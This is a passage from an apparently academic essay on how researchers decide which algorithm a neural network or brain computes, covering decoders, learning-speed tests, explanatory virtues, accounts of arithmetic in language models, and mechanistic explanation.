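Response times can also mislead. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an island, picture it, and shift their attention from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, which Kosslyn took as evidence that they were scanning something like an inner picture. Pylyshyn replied that people know real scanning takes longer over longer distances, and could be reproducing those longer times when asked to imagine scanning. If so, the times reflect what people know about the world rather than the format in which they store the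 map.

For many artificial networks, running time provides little evidence about the algorithm. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same multiplications and additions for every input of a given size. The five-layer transformer from the debate about gradient descent, for example, does as much work on an easy set of examples as on a hard one. Every input would take about the same time whichever algorithm the weights implemented, so by timing the network we would learn about the chip. The number of layers does rule out some algorithms, since a network with three hidden layers can't do 94 additions one after another. But a single unit can add 94 inputs at once, so the limit rules out fewer algorithms than one might expect.

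Language models that write out their working before answering are a partial exception. They run through their layers once for each piece of text they produce, so longer working means more computation. The length of the working is therefore evidence about the whole procedure, including the written text, but provides little evidence about the computation within a single pass.

A comparison of two systems can sometimes use their errors instead of the time they take. Von Oswald and colleagues' single-layer network and gradient descent got worse in the same way when the inputs came from a wider range, which is a shared pattern of difficulty in Pylyshyn's sense. But networks tend to do badly on inputs that were rare in training, whichever algorithm they use, so matching errors may only show that both systems do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

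### Predicting internal activity

Neuroscientists and network researchers can also test whether a proposed computation predicts what happens inside the system. If a network computes 2(x + 1) in two steps, then x + 1 should be present somewhere between input and output. To look for it, researchers usually train a decoder, which is a formula that estimates a variable from the activations of a layer. The standard kind is linear:

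$$\hat{v} = c_0 + \sum_i c_i\,a_i$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the estimate of the variable and the $a_i$ are the activations in the layer. The researcher chooses the numbers $c_i$ that make the estimates most accurate on one set of inputs, then checks the estimates on another set. Neuroscientists also use regression in the other direction, to predict a neuron's activity from a model's variables.

Successful decoding may not show which algorithm a network uses. Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2 and looked in each hidden layer for two intermediate values: x + 1, which a network would compute if it added 1 and then doubled, and 2x, which it would compute if it doubled and then added 2. They could decode both perfectly from every layer. Halving 2x and adding 1 gives x + 1, so if a linear decoder can read one value from a layer, another linear decoder can read the other.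 The decoding results therefore support both algorithms.

Even for other variables, which don't convert into each other so easily, a decoder shows only that a layer carries some information, not that later layers use it. A network that sorts shapes may carry information about their colour just because colour was in the input. Geiger and colleagues hold that to represent something, a system must carry information about it, use that information, and be capable of getting it wrong. To find out whether a network uses a value, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

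The choice of decoder also affects the result. A decoder with hidden layers of its own can multiply two numbers that the network merely passes along, and its success would then be due to the decoder. Researchers often insist on linear decoders for this reason. The restriction also makes some sense because every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so whatever a weighted sum can recover is easy for the network to use. Geiger and colleagues call the restriction a decent heuristic, but note that some neuroscientists consider it too permissive and others too restrictive.

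In practice, a good fit to internal activity often persuades people. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues trained a network to sort images into eight categories, such as animals, boats and faces, without using any data from brains. As Elber-Dorozko recounts in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, activity in its highest layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a late visual area of monkeys' brains, about twice as much as other models did. Its middle layers predicted responses in an earlier visual area about as well. Some researchers concluded that such networks explain how the brain recognises objects. Elber-Dorozko agrees that the predictions are valuable but argues that they can't establish which computation the brain performs, because a model can correlate with a system that performs an essentially different one. She thinks that the origins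 of a capacity should count as evidence too.

### The neurons that seemed to encode value

She had already found a case of this with a colleague. Many neuroscientists believe that when an animal chooses between two actions, neurons in its striatum (a region deep in the brain) represent how much reward to expect from each. In the usual model, the animal updates the value $Q$ of an action every time it takes that action:

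$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - Q_{\text{old}})$$

where $R$ is 1 if a reward follows and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the value is 0.5, a reward raises the value to 0.55 and a disappointment lowers it to 0.45. Researchers estimate these values from an animal's choices, then look for neurons whose firing correlates with the value of exactly one action. Studies using such methods had reported that between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons pass.

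Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the method on simulated neurons, whose workings they knew. Their simulated animal chose between two actions through four blocks of trials, and the chances of reward changed from block to block. In one block, the first action was rewarded 10% of the time and the second 50%. When they simulated neurons whose firing depended on the value of one action, the method identified 42% of them as value neurons. They then simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted at random and had nothing to do with the task. The method classed 42% of those as value neurons too, although it should have classed slightly fewer than 10% that way by chance.

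They repeated the test by pairing old recordings of real neurons with the choices of the simulated animal, so the neurons could not have encoded the values in question. The method wrongly identified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as encoding them.

The false positives arise because values and firing rates both drift slowly, values as the animal learns and firing rates for other reasons. Two slowly drifting quantities will often seem related over a short period, as a child's height and the price of bread may. The usual statistical test assumes that trials are independent, but neighbouring trials carry much the same information, so the test reports significant correlations far too often. Adding more trials doesn't solve the problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing a neuron's correlation with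 the values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test still detected 29% of the genuine value neurons in their simulation, so the fall was not simply due to an inability to detect them.

Their second result is more relevant to choosing between computations. They simulated an animal that doesn't compute values. It keeps one number, its tendency to choose the first action over the second, and adjusts it after each outcome. They fitted the value model to this animal's choices, and simulated neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing the first action. The standard method classed 38% of these as value neurons. The probability of choosing an action rises and falls with the difference between the two fitted values, so it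 correlates with both, but in noisy data often only one correlation is strong enough to count. The value model therefore predicted activity in a system that was running a different algorithm.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They applied four stricter tests to the rat data, after checking on simulated unrelated neurons that each test gave only about 5% false positives. Under three of the tests, value signals remained above chance in every region of the rat brain except one part of the striatum. The fourth test, which compared sessions, detected fewer value signals, but still found them in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. They think this test may be too strict for their data, because their sessions resembled one another. Most of their value neurons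 also tracked the sum of the two values, the difference between them, or both.

So drift probably doesn't explain all the value signals. In the rats, neural activity correlated more strongly with the sum of the values than with their difference, which counts against the idea that the neurons encode only the probability of a choice. But an animal might track how rewarding its situation is overall without computing a value for each action, so the correlations still fit more than one algorithm.

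Someone studying an artificial network can largely avoid the problem of drift by fixing the weights and presenting inputs in random order as often as necessary. Better data don't remove the second problem, which is that two algorithms may use intermediate values that correlate across the inputs, so activations that fit one will to some extent fit the other. The intermediate values x + 1 and 2x, for example, correlate perfectly.

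### Predicting what the network will learn quickly

Morrison proposes to look at learning speed instead. Psychologists have long used this idea. In 1948 Edward Tolman argued that rats that had wandered around a maze must have formed a map of it, because they were quicker to learn routes through it. More generally, a new task is easier to learn if one can reuse earlier learning, so the tasks that come easily are a clue to what has already been learned.

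Suppose the network that computes 2x + 2 must now learn a different rule. Morrison counts how many adjustments each of the three proposals would need. To learn 4x + 2, a network that uses 2x + 2 only has to change its multiplier from 2 to 4, while a network that uses 2(x + 1) has to change two numbers, because 4x + 2 in that form is 4(x + ½). To learn 4x + 4, the second network only has to change its multiplier, to get 4(x + 1), while the first has to change both its multiplier and the number it adds. A network that has memorised its answers must replace all four of them in either case.

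| What the network does now | Adjustments to learn 4x + 2 | Adjustments to learn 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

If fewer adjustments mean faster learning, we can distinguish two algorithms that give the same output for every input. Morrison goes further and defines which algorithm a network implements by how many learning events it needs to learn other mappings. On his view, no part of the network has to correspond to x + 1 or 2x.

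He illustrates the definition with two networks that have one input unit, hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. They differed only in their random starting weights. He trained both on 2x + 2, then trained them further on new rules. The first network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster than 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2, while the second learned the latter three faster. By his definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but may implement 2(x + 1), and the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but may implement 2x + 2.

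The experiment with 100 networks of the same design is a larger version of this. Morrison and colleagues compared each network's learning on six pairs of new rules, and ascribed an algorithm to it only if at least five of the six comparisons favoured the same one. They ascribed 2(x + 1) to 54 networks, 2x + 2 to 13, and neither to the remaining 33. If each comparison had been a coin toss, about 22 networks would have qualified for either algorithm, but 67 did. However, the six comparisons are not independent, because a network that learns 4x + 4 more easily than 4x + 2 is likely to learn 8x + 8 more easily than 8x + 2 for the same reason. The result shows that most of the networks consistently learn one kind of rule more easily, which might be because of an algorithm or something else about their weights.

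Other methods did not reliably detect the leaning, whatever it is. The networks were trained on numbers between −50 and 50, and their accuracy did not reveal it even on inputs as large as 600. Comparing their activations did not reveal it either, and a decoder that predicted the algorithm from the weights was right at most 65% of the time.

Morrison and colleagues found similar differences in networks that classify images. The correct label depended partly on which of two groups a shape belonged to. For example, squares and circles might be in one group and ellipses and capsules in the other. A network might have a joint detector for each group or a separate detector for each shape. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping faster. Using this prediction, the researchers classified 29 of 60 networks as having joint detectors and 24 as having separate detectors. With pictures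 of three-dimensional objects, the figures were 20 and 36.

### Whether the algorithm can depend on the learning rule

Under Morrison's definition, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and its training data, a surprising consequence that he accepts. He and his colleagues built a network by hand to show what this means for the learning rule. It has two weights, both equal to 2. One multiplies the input, the other multiplies a constant 1, and the output is the sum of the two products. Anyone who looked at its parts would say it computes 2x + 2.

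Under ordinary gradient descent, the network learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as that algorithm predicts, because only the first weight has to change. If the learning rule also penalises differences between the two weights, the network learns 4x + 4 faster instead. The weights can stay equal as they both go from 2 to 4, but to learn 4x + 2 they have to move apart, which the penalty slows. By the definition, the network now implements 2(x + 1), even though its weights and its activations on every input are the same as before.

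On almost any theory, a network's original training data influence which algorithm it ends up with, because they shape its weights. On Morrison's definition, the examples used to teach it a new rule could matter too. A network that computes 2x + 2 already gives the right answer for 4x + 2 when the input is 0, and for 4x + 4 when the input is −1. It will therefore seem to learn 4x + 2 almost at once if we choose examples close to 0, and 4x + 4 if we choose them close to −1. This can't explain the result with 100 networks, because with inputs spread evenly between −50 and 50, the starting errors for the two rules differ by only about 0.1%, with the slight advantage going to 4x + 2. But the definition still needs a standard set of examples as well as a standard learning rule, and someone would have to justify the choice.

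Chalmers's theory also counts what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, so one could cite it to defend the definition's dependence on the learning rule. But the transitions in Chalmers's theory depend on the system's own causal structure. A brain's learning rule is arguably part of that structure, because the brain changes its own connections. An artificial network's learning rule usually belongs to a separate program that engineers run during training and can replace. Once the network is in use with fixed weights, it may never learn again, and we could continue its training with either rule. The definition therefore seems more natural for brains than for the networks on which Morrison tested it.

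Morrison and colleagues leave open whether a network's parts or its learning speed determines which algorithm it implements. If the parts do, learning speed gives the wrong answer for the hand-built network under the second rule, and we have no independent reason to trust it for the others. If learning speed does, a network can implement an algorithm without having any parts that correspond to its steps. They also accept that the method requires a system that learns, and that it might need too much data to be practical for the largest language models.

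Learning speed is still worth measuring because it predicts something that outputs and decoders missed, and because people who plan to retrain a network want to know which tasks it will learn easily. It is less clear that learning speed identifies the steps by which a network gets from 3 to 8, since the two products in the hand-built network are 6 and 2 under either learning rule.

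## Asking what the proposed computation explains

On the explanatory criterion, we should ascribe to a system whichever computation figures in the best explanation of what the system can do. We can measure learning speed to find out which rule a network will learn quickly without explaining how it gets from 3 to 8.

Something that predicts a result often explains it too, but not always. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a reported shark attack could be a good sign that ice cream sales will be above average that day. The attack doesn't explain the sales, because hot weather probably sends people both into the sea and to the ice cream stalls. The same can be true of a computation. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations, a model that computes values predicted neural activity well but explained it badly, because the simulated animal computed no values.

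### Predicting a brain and explaining vision

This distinction matters in a dispute about vision. Yamins and his colleagues found that networks trained to sort images predict the activity of neurons in the visual system, but researchers disagree about whether such networks also explain how the visual system works. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues accept that the networks predict this activity and ask what else an explanation would need. They don't take a side, because they think the two sides are often answering different questions.

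Researchers disagree partly because they differ on what counts as an explanation. Mismatches, such as the tendency of these networks to classify objects by texture, are a serious problem for researchers who require an accurate account of the causes inside the visual system, but those who mainly want insight into how the system is organised can tolerate many of them. Researchers also disagree about which features of the network are supposed to be true of the brain. Many claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but nobody claims that a layer has as many units as an area has neurons.

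That second claim can be tested. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sexton and Love (2022) mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and measured how well the network then sorted images. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when mapped onto a late layer. If layers and areas corresponded in order, early areas should have matched early layers. The result counts against one explanation that people have drawn from the network, but it doesn't change how accurate the network's predictions are.

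An artificial network can also be the thing we want to explain, with an algorithm as the model. We then have to be just as clear about which of the algorithm's features we attribute to the network. Von Oswald and colleagues' single layer makes the same predictions as a step of gradient descent without storing the improved multiplier anywhere. The claim that it "performs gradient descent" is therefore true if it means only that the layer computes the correction one step would produce, but false if it means that the layer also stores the improved multiplier.

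### Explaining by naming a function

Frances Egan argues that we can explain a capacity by naming the mathematical function that a system computes, even if we know almost nothing about its parts. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, calls this function-theoretic explanation, and one of her main examples is Marr's account of how we see edges. The function is

$$\left(\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2}{\partial y^2}\right)(G * I)$$

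where $I$ is the brightness at each point of the image and $G * I$ is the image after a slight blurring, which removes specks. The derivatives measure how fast the rate of change is itself changing, across and down the image.

For example, a row of six points might have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Without the blurring, adding each inner point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The results change from positive to negative between the third and fourth points, where the edge is.

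This arithmetic explains seeing only once we add that sharp changes in brightness usually come from something real, such as the boundary of an object or a shadow. If brightness changed at random, a creature that computed the same function would see nothing useful. Egan makes the same point about Shimon Ullman's theory of how we see the shape of moving objects. Ullman proposed that the visual system takes three views of four points (not all in one plane) and works out the only rigid arrangement that fits. This method works because most objects keep their shape as they move, so we should expect it to have trouble with objects that don't.

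Mathematicians also understood these functions long before anyone applied them to vision. Once we know that a device adds or integrates, we can predict what it will do on a huge range of inputs we have never tried.

Some philosophers think that explaining a system means revealing its mechanism, and they object that Egan's explanations are only descriptions. Kaplan and Craver, for instance, require a model's variables to match the parts of the mechanism. A model that only specifies a function summarises what the system does, or perhaps describes how it *might* do it. Kaplan thinks such a model leaves us unable to distinguish a possible way of producing the behaviour from the actual one.

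Egan replies that Kepler's laws describe the planets' motion mathematically, but nobody thinks the planets compute those laws. Saying that the visual system computes Marr's function adds the claim that it detects edges *by* computing that function. She also doubts that there is a sharp line between accounts of how a system might work and accounts of how it does work. A hypothesis starts as the first kind and becomes the second as supporting evidence comes in.

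Her best example against the mechanists concerns eye movements. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must remember where the eyes are pointing. In Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals of eye velocity and keeps a running total, which is the eye's position. Every unit connects to every other, and only the state of the whole network stands for a position. No part of the network therefore corresponds to the variable "eye position", so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the model would not be explanatory. But saying that the network adds up the velocities does seem to explain why the eyes stay where they are. I think Egan is right about this, though her argument shows only that such a claim would be explanatory if it were true. We still need evidence that it is true, and she agrees that an account of the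 algorithm and the neurons would increase our confidence.

The approach is less helpful for many trained networks. Marr's function is informative because it explains the capacity to see edges in terms of something different, second derivatives. If engineers train a network to multiply and it does, saying that it computes multiplication tells us little we didn't know. Gradient descent is a better example, because it differs from the capacity it is proposed to explain, which is learning from a prompt. Specifying a function also doesn't specify the algorithm that computes it. The expressions 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) name the same function, so on Egan's view they explain equally well until we ask for the further details that she says a complete explanation needs.

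### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi started from two explanations that each looked sound but contradicted each other. Two teams in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what inside a trained network causes its behavior, had explained how the same network solves a problem from algebra, combining two elements of a group. An example of this problem is finding the single reshuffling of a pack of cards that has the same effect as two reshufflings in a row.

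To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect what they call explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They think that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the quantity

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. They borrow an illustration from the physicist David Deutsch. A Greek myth explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was away, and one could swap in other gods without changing any prediction. The tilt of the earth's axis also explains winter, but if we change the tilt, the predictions change too.

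We can apply the virtues to two rival explanations of how a network multiplies. One is that it computes partial products and sums them, and the other is that it adds one number repeatedly. The only data are the network's answers.

| Virtue | Meaning | Which algorithm it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives high probability to the data already collected | Neither |
| Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions | Neither |
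| Fruitfulness | Gives high probability to data collected later | Neither |
| Unification | Connects observations that seemed separate | Neither |
| Simplicity | Mentions few things, or has a short description | Probably successive addition |
| Hard to vary | Small edits make it worse overall | Whichever is simpler |
| Prior probability | Fits what we already knew | Depends on what we knew |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks | Depends on the principles |

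The first four rows are ties because all four virtues depend on the probabilities that an explanation assigns to observations, and two algorithms for the same function assign the same probabilities to every answer. Simplicity does separate them, since "start from zero and keep adding 23" is a shorter recipe than one that has to handle tens and units. But by that standard, successive addition would be the better explanation of *every* network that multiplies correctly, including the one whose weights Roth wanted to derive from the partial-products program. Since the result would be the same whatever is inside the network, it can't be evidence of which algorithm the network uses. The ranking also depends on how simplicity is measured. Partial products is the longer recipe but takes far fewer steps, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that finding the right measure for networks is an open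 problem.

Prior knowledge can help more. For example, we may know that a network has too few layers to perform a long series of additions. General principles about what training produces would help in the same way, but the field has few so far.

The ties also break once the data include activations, because the two algorithms call for different intermediate results. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require explanations to fit the activations too. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate results it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations. For 23 × 14, an explanation by partial products would be explanatorily faithful only if something in the network matched 92 and 230. This requirement is clearly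 right, but applying it takes a way to tell when a list of activations "matches" the number 92, and the virtues don't provide one.

They also recommend a method called compact proofs, which avoids some of this difficulty. A researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This can always be done by checking every input, such as all 10,000 pairs for a network that multiplies numbers below 100. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of a bound nearly as high, since someone who knows how the network works doesn't need to check every case. An algorithm that the weights don't follow should be of little use in the proof, even if it gives the right answers, so the method could in principle favour partial products over successive addition. Nobody yet knows how to make it work for much larger networks.

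The brute-force proof also shows why accuracy isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the full record of a network's arithmetic on an input a valid explanation but not a *good* one, because it is enormously complicated and we can't learn anything from it about other inputs.

### A network that gets one pair wrong

Once we weigh simplicity against accuracy, we have to decide what to say about errors. The clearest case is Geiger and colleagues' network that misjudges one pair.

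The task comes from research on children and animals. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to output whether the relation in the first pair is the same as the relation in the second. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of squares and a pair of circles, because both pairs match, and also for a square with a triangle and a circle with a star, because neither pair matches. The simple algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether those two results agree.

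Now suppose that a network follows these steps, except that a circle and a slightly squashed circle put it into the state that it normally has for matching objects. Shown two squares followed by this pair, it says "yes" when the answer is "no". There are two ways to describe it:

- The network performs the simple algorithm and makes a mistake. It took the two shapes to be the same.
- The network performs a more complicated algorithm perfectly. One of its steps is "decide whether the two objects match, or are a circle and a squashed circle".

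The theory of implementation that Geiger and colleagues defend supports the second description. But we also want to say that the network answered wrongly *because* it represented the shapes as the same, which we can say only if we judge its answers against the simple algorithm.

The first description therefore needs a standard of correctness that the network can fail to meet, and it isn't obvious where that standard comes from. Egan's account of mistakes doesn't quite provide one. She thinks we make sense of a system's errors by ascribing a function to it, as when we say that a drunk person's hand misses a cup because the brain miscalculated the distance. In her examples, something has disturbed the system's normal working, such as alcohol in the brain or water in a calculator. But nothing has disturbed this network, and it will give the same wrong answer again tomorrow. We also can't take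 the standard from the function the network computes, because that function is what's in dispute.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the error might be real if a larger system treats it as an error. If the network belongs to a system that detects the wrong answer and adjusts the weights, then the simple algorithm is the ideal the system is moving towards. That seems a good answer for a child who is still learning, but it doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights. For that network, we can appeal to what its engineers wanted. They wanted "no" for two squares followed by the circle and the squashed circle, so the final answer is wrong. But this doesn't show that an earlier step was wrong, because the engineers never required the network to have that step.

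The complicated description avoids all this, but if we treat every departure from a rule as obedience to a longer rule, no network ever makes a mistake. On the theory of representation that Geiger and colleagues use, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. So if we always prefer the more accurate algorithm, we may no longer be justified in saying that the network's inner states represent sameness, or anything else.

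Simplicity may not tell us whether a network follows a simple algorithm with random errors or an algorithm that includes an exception. We can check this with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for being hard to vary, if we measure both of its terms in bits. Suppose the network judges all 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 objects and gets one wrong. An algorithm with an exception has to specify that pair, which takes about 13 bits. The simple algorithm saves those bits, but it has to allow for random errors at a rate of one in 10,000, which lowers the log of its accuracy by about 15 bits. Stating that there is an exception, or that there is an error rate, takes a few more bits in either case. The two descriptions therefore score nearly the same.

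If we run all the pairs ten times, the network makes the same error ten times. Describing these as random errors then takes about 147 bits, while naming the exception still takes 13. So the complicated algorithm scores better on the formula, and its lead grows the longer we test. This correctly counts against the idea that the error is random. But people who call the error a mistake usually mean that it departs from what the network is *for*, not that it is random. A formula that weighs accuracy against length has no term for the network's purpose.

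I would want to know why the network gets that pair wrong. A squashed circle looks a lot like a circle, so perhaps the network responds "match" whenever two objects are similar enough, rather than testing whether they are the same. This third description is about as short as the simple algorithm, accounts for the error without listing it as an exception, and predicts errors on other pairs that look alike. If the network makes those errors, the third description is better than either of the original two. If it doesn't, and the error is unrelated to anything else the network does, then it matters much less what we call the computation.

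Geiger and colleagues reach a similar view. They separate the question of which algorithms a network implements from the question of which of them gives a good explanation, and say that the second depends on what we want to know. Usually we want to know what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a child compares shapes and faces correctly, and we explain this by the three simple steps. We then expect the child to compare arrows correctly too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, we conclude that the steps never dealt with sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which this kind of reasoning helped to predict language models' behaviour. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new versions changed incidental details such as the currency.

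### How language models add

We can try the criterion on addition in large language models, which nobody built to add. They learn to add mostly by predicting text, and researchers have given at least three explanations of how they do it.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, propose that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each of many units responds to a simple feature of a problem or its result and raises the scores of certain answers. They describe one unit in layer 30 by two such features: the result lies between 4 and 6, and its digits fit the pattern 005. As expected, the answers whose scores this unit raises most are "5", "005" and "05". But the top ten also include 948 and 891, which fit neither description. A unit like this can't do arithmetic by itself. On this account, the right answer gets the highest score because many units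 raise it, while the other answers they raise differ from unit to unit.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) find that language models store a number as a point on a helix, a curve that climbs steadily as it circles, like a spiral staircase. The point's height gives the number's rough size. If each turn spans ten consecutive integers, the point's direction from the central axis gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model then adds by combining rotations, which they call the "Clock" algorithm.

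For 36 + 59, picture a clock face with ten hours. Each step is 36 degrees, so 36 points to 6 (216 degrees) and 59 points to 9 (324 degrees). Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and then 180 degrees, and this points to 5. In coordinates, the rotation uses a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the layers of ordinary units numbered 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads (the parts of attention layers that move information between positions in the text), turn it into an answer. They also compared the helix with principal component analysis, a general-purpose method of summarising activations that doesn't assume a helix. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a 27-dimensional summary from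 principal component analysis. They report the helix for the sum in all three models they studied.

The third account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. It describes two parallel paths that a language model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the total and the other finds the last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

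These three theories could largely all be true of one network, even though two of the titles practically contradict each other. The two paths look very much like the two things that a helix stores, rough size and last digit. The heuristics can fit in as well. For example, a unit could receive the position on the ten-hour clock, with a weight of −1 on the cosine and 0 on the sine. Its total is 1 if the result ends in 5, about 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. With a threshold of 0.9, the unit comes on exactly when the result ends in 5. A researcher cataloguing units could correctly record it as the heuristic "result ends in 5", and a researcher studying the whole layer could correctly call it part of reading the clock.

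The accounts of addition therefore answer somewhat different questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations in this field by the level of organisation they describe, the kind of analysis, the stretch of time they cover, and how widely they are supposed to apply. The accounts of addition differ most in their level of organisation and in how widely they are supposed to apply. Nikankin and colleagues describe single units, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the shape formed by the activations of whole layers. Lindsey and colleagues' two paths explain how a model answers one particular sum, whereas the Clock algorithm is supposed to hold for many sums and several models.

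*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, uses the same base-10 mechanism to calculate with weekdays, months and hours. The mechanism has circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, rather than a separate circle for each kind of problem, such as one with seven steps for the days of the week. This sharing is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by unification. It is the best evidence here that the model has an algorithm, because we would not expect tricks learned separately for each kind of problem to share parts. It also gives us grounds to expect right answers to new problems, as long as this mechanism controls the output.

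The same work also partly supports the other side. The mechanism consists of several computations running in parallel, and each is ambiguous without the others. For example, 5 and 95 fall at the same point on a circle of ten steps. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* therefore warns against the phrase "*the* addition circuit", which suggests one self-contained device.

One disagreement doesn't seem to come from asking different questions. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard computing the helix for the sum as the crux of the Clock algorithm, so they take the presence of that helix as compelling evidence that the models use the algorithm. But if a model stores all its numbers on helices, then *any* method of finding 95 would leave 95 on a helix. The model might get there by rotating 36 and 59, or it might have many units that respond to particular combinations of digits and together produce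 the right point. In the first case the heuristics only read the answer off the helix, and in the second they do the adding. The two methods might lead to different errors. Slightly misreading the helix should give answers that are off by one or by ten, whereas adding with separate heuristics should fail on sums that too few of them cover.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. For now, I think the Clock algorithm is better supported as an account of how these models store the sum than of how they compute it.

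## Taking apart a network whose every part can be inspected

Mechanists, philosophers who hold that explaining a system means revealing its mechanism, think a system performs a computation if its steps map onto the system's working parts. An artificial network seems ideal for applying this criterion, because anyone with the network's files can find every part without a microscope or an electrode.

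### What mechanists ask for

A mechanistic explanation starts from a phenomenon, which is something the system does that needs explaining. It then describes the system's parts, their activities, and how they are organised. For example, a toilet cistern refills to the same level after every flush. Its parts include a float, an arm and a valve. As the water rises, it lifts the float, which tilts the arm and closes the valve. The organisation matters because the same parts would make the cistern overflow if the arm were fitted so that a rising float opened the valve.

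Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes it. Holding down the float in a toilet cistern makes the cistern overflow, and flushing the cistern makes the float drop, so the float belongs. A sticker on the lid does not belong, because it neither affects how the cistern fills and flushes nor is affected by it.

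Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* describes Kaplan and Craver's rule for models. A model explains a capacity if its variables map onto the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables map onto causal relations between those parts. For example, if a network multiplies 23 by 14 by adding the partial products 92 and 230, the parts that correspond to 92 and 230 must also influence the part that corresponds to their sum, 322.

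Few explanations meet this standard in full. A mechanism sketch is a description with gaps, such as "something shuts off the water when the cistern is full". A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which researchers can fill in for particular cases. Grujičić's example is protein synthesis, whose schema is "DNA → RNA → protein". The claim that a network multiplies by partial products is a sketch until somebody finds where the network stores the 92.

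### Whether a network is a mechanism at all

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) discusses an objection that strict mechanists might raise, that a network isn't the right sort of thing to have a mechanism. Craver's standard of completeness requires an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, and the description of a network usually mentions no physical parts. No piece of silicon corresponds to a single unit, because the chip computes whole layers as operations on arrays of numbers and reuses the same circuits for each layer. On this view, a network is only an abstract description, and the mechanism is in the chip.

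Rabiza replies that the abstract description still constrains the hardware. Any device that runs the network needs enough separate states to keep the activations apart, and must make them depend on one another as the weights specify. The description is therefore a mechanism sketch that leaves out physical details, which researchers rarely need unless, for example, they are trying to run a large model on a phone. He adds that Piccinini's theory of computation allows for mechanisms defined purely by mathematics. A Turing machine's tape and processing device have functions, and their organised activities explain what the machine computes, even if nobody builds it.

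The reply about constraints seems sufficient here, although "sketch" is a slightly odd word for the result, because a sketch normally improves as we fill in the gaps. If we filled in everything about the chip, we would learn nothing more about whether the network multiplies by partial products. The appeal to Piccinini has the problem raised earlier, that training gives a clear purpose only to a network's answers.

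### The case for studying networks like organisms

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Its main objection to other methods is that each one answers a narrow question, such as which words or pixels influenced a particular output. One of its examples is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a "phone" label on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain why it had that influence. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

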